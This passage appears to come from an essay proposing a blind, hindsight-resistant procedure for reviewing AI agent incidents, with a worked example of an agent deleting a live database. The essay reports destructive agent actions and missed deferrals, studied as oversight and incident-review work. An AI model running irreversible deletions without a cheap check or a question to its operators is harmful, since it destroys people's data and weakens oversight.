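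The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR wants investigators to establish what drove an agent's behaviour and how training produced it. METR also wants them to have complete transcripts and be able to rerun the model in similar situations. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so most companies will need a much shorter review for ordinary accidents.

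### A procedure for reviewing an agent's decision

The following procedure combines these remedies. It needs a coordinator, who knows the outcomes and does not judge any file, and about three reviewers.

1. The coordinator assembles a packet. For each accident, it also contains several uneventful runs with a similar action, and several in which the agent asked and the human told it to go ahead.
2. The coordinator cuts every transcript just before the agent acted or asked, keeps everything the model had received by then, and removes severity labels and later comments.
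3. Each reviewer separately estimates p, L, c and q, notes any cheaper precaution, and gives one reason why the action might go well and one why it might go badly. The reviewer then writes "ask" or "go ahead".
4. An engineer reruns the model from the cut, in a copy of the environment where it can do no harm, and counts how often it asks.
5. The reviewers discuss their answers and settle the verdict, and only then does the coordinator reveal what happened. They may reopen the verdict only by pointing to something in the transcript before the cut.
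6. The company uses the outcome to revise its estimates for future runs.

Because the cut comes before the agent's choice, reviewers don't know whether the agent acted or asked. The same question can reveal both missed and needless deferrals. When a run is long and no single step looks decisive, the coordinator can cut it at several points and give each version to different reviewers.

The reviewers discuss the case after answering separately because groups may judge it with a little less hindsight bias. Peters cites a few studies in which groups of three to five people showed slightly less of this bias than individuals. He also cites evidence that people think harder when they must justify themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know, so a manager who has a view on the accident should not share it with the reviewers.

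Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, on agents or on anything else. The evidence for its parts varies:

| Step | Closest evidence | Status for agent reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the outcome and mix in other files | Semelka and colleagues did both, with one disputed scan | Proposal |
| Record estimates first | People and models still changed their ratings after learning the outcome | Proposal, which depends on fixing the verdict too |
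| Give reasons for different outcomes | Less bias on 10 of 18 questions, more on 2 | Proposal |
| Rerun the model from the cut | Anthropic used this on real incidents | Tested as a way to study behaviour, not to make reviews fairer |
| Revise estimates afterwards | Bayes' rule | The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has tested whether companies can keep it apart from blame |

Three reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each of 12 files need 12 hours in total, which costs about $1,200 at $100 an hour. That is reasonable after the loss of a $10,000 database but not after every small mishap. A language model could read the other files, and a fresh session would contain no information about the accident, which a colleague may have heard about.

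### One file from the packet

Suppose the seventh file in a packet is a run of the clean-up script. Before the cut, the agent has listed twelve databases whose names begin with "test". Eleven names include a date from last year, and one doesn't. The coordinator adds that, before this run, scripts with an undated name on the list had destroyed one live database in 200 runs. The reviewers write:

| Reviewer | p | L | c | q | Harm a question would prevent | Verdict |
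| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.3% | $10,000 | $50 | 0.8 | $24 | Go ahead |
| B | 0.5% | $15,000 | $50 | 0.6 | $45 | Go ahead |
| C | 1.0% | $10,000 | $50 | 0.7 | $70 | Ask |

The middle values of the estimates give a threshold of 50/(0.7 × 10,000), or 0.71%, and a risk of 0.5%. The agent could go ahead without asking because the risk is below the threshold, but it is not far below, and a disagreement like this one is a sign that the case is close.

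All three reviewers also note that one more command would have shown when each database last received data. If this check costs $1 in time and would identify nine out of ten live databases, it would prevent 0.5% × 0.9 × $10,000 = $45 of expected damage, so the agent should have run it. The reviewers named the check before they knew that anything had gone wrong, so their choice was not affected by hindsight.

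In 20 reruns from the cut, the model runs the script at once in 16, makes the check first in 3 and asks in 1. It therefore usually skips the check, although with so few reruns the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The coordinator then reveals that the agent ran the script without the check and that the undated database was live. This doesn't change the verdict that the agent was right not to ask but should have run the check. Reviewer C, who wanted it to ask, gets no extra credit, because the accident doesn't show that 1% was the better estimate at the time.

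The accident raises the estimated risk for future runs to about 1.0% (two losses in 201 runs), which is above the threshold. The agent should now ask about undated names unless the company adds the check, which would cut the risk to about 0.1%. The company should therefore add the check and leave its approval rule alone. A reviewer who had started from the lost database might well have demanded approval for every deletion.

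### How the outcome can leak

Accidents make up a far larger share of a packet than of ordinary runs, so reviewers may overestimate the risk. The coordinator should tell them that the mixture is artificial and give them the real accident rate up to the day of the decision, as in the seventh file.

Blind reviewers could also be too lenient, because people may underestimate the chance of accidents that have not happened yet. A company can check this over time. If the reviewers' average estimate of the chance of harm is 0.5% for randomly chosen runs, about 5 of the next 1,000 runs should do harm. If 12 do, bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, and the company should raise the reviewers' estimates.

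Severity is the hardest thing to hide from reviewers, because it often determines which files are reviewed. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes mock jurors who used the severity of an injury to decide whether the defendant was liable, although it should have affected only the damages. Reviewers who don't know the severity can still be influenced by imagining it. In Groebe's second experiment, some jurors in a split trial read about a minor flood elsewhere, then wrote down the most likely damage from the Duluth flood, and 52% of them held the city liable. Among those who read about a disastrous flood elsewhere and wrote down the most severe damage the Duluth flood could have done, 76% held the city liable.

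If a company assembles packets only after disasters, its reviewers will assume there was a disaster no matter what the coordinator removes. The company could instead review a packet every month, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and include small accidents as well as large ones. It could use reviewers from another team, who are less likely to have heard about the incident. It could also set L in advance for each kind of data, so that nobody has to decide how much customer records are worth just after losing them.

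The coordinator can test for leaks by asking reviewers which files they think ended badly and why. Guessing better than chance does not prove a leak, because accidents are more common in risky runs. A reason like "They wouldn't show us this one otherwise" is a better sign of one, because it relies on evidence the agent didn't have, unlike a reason such as "The name had no date."
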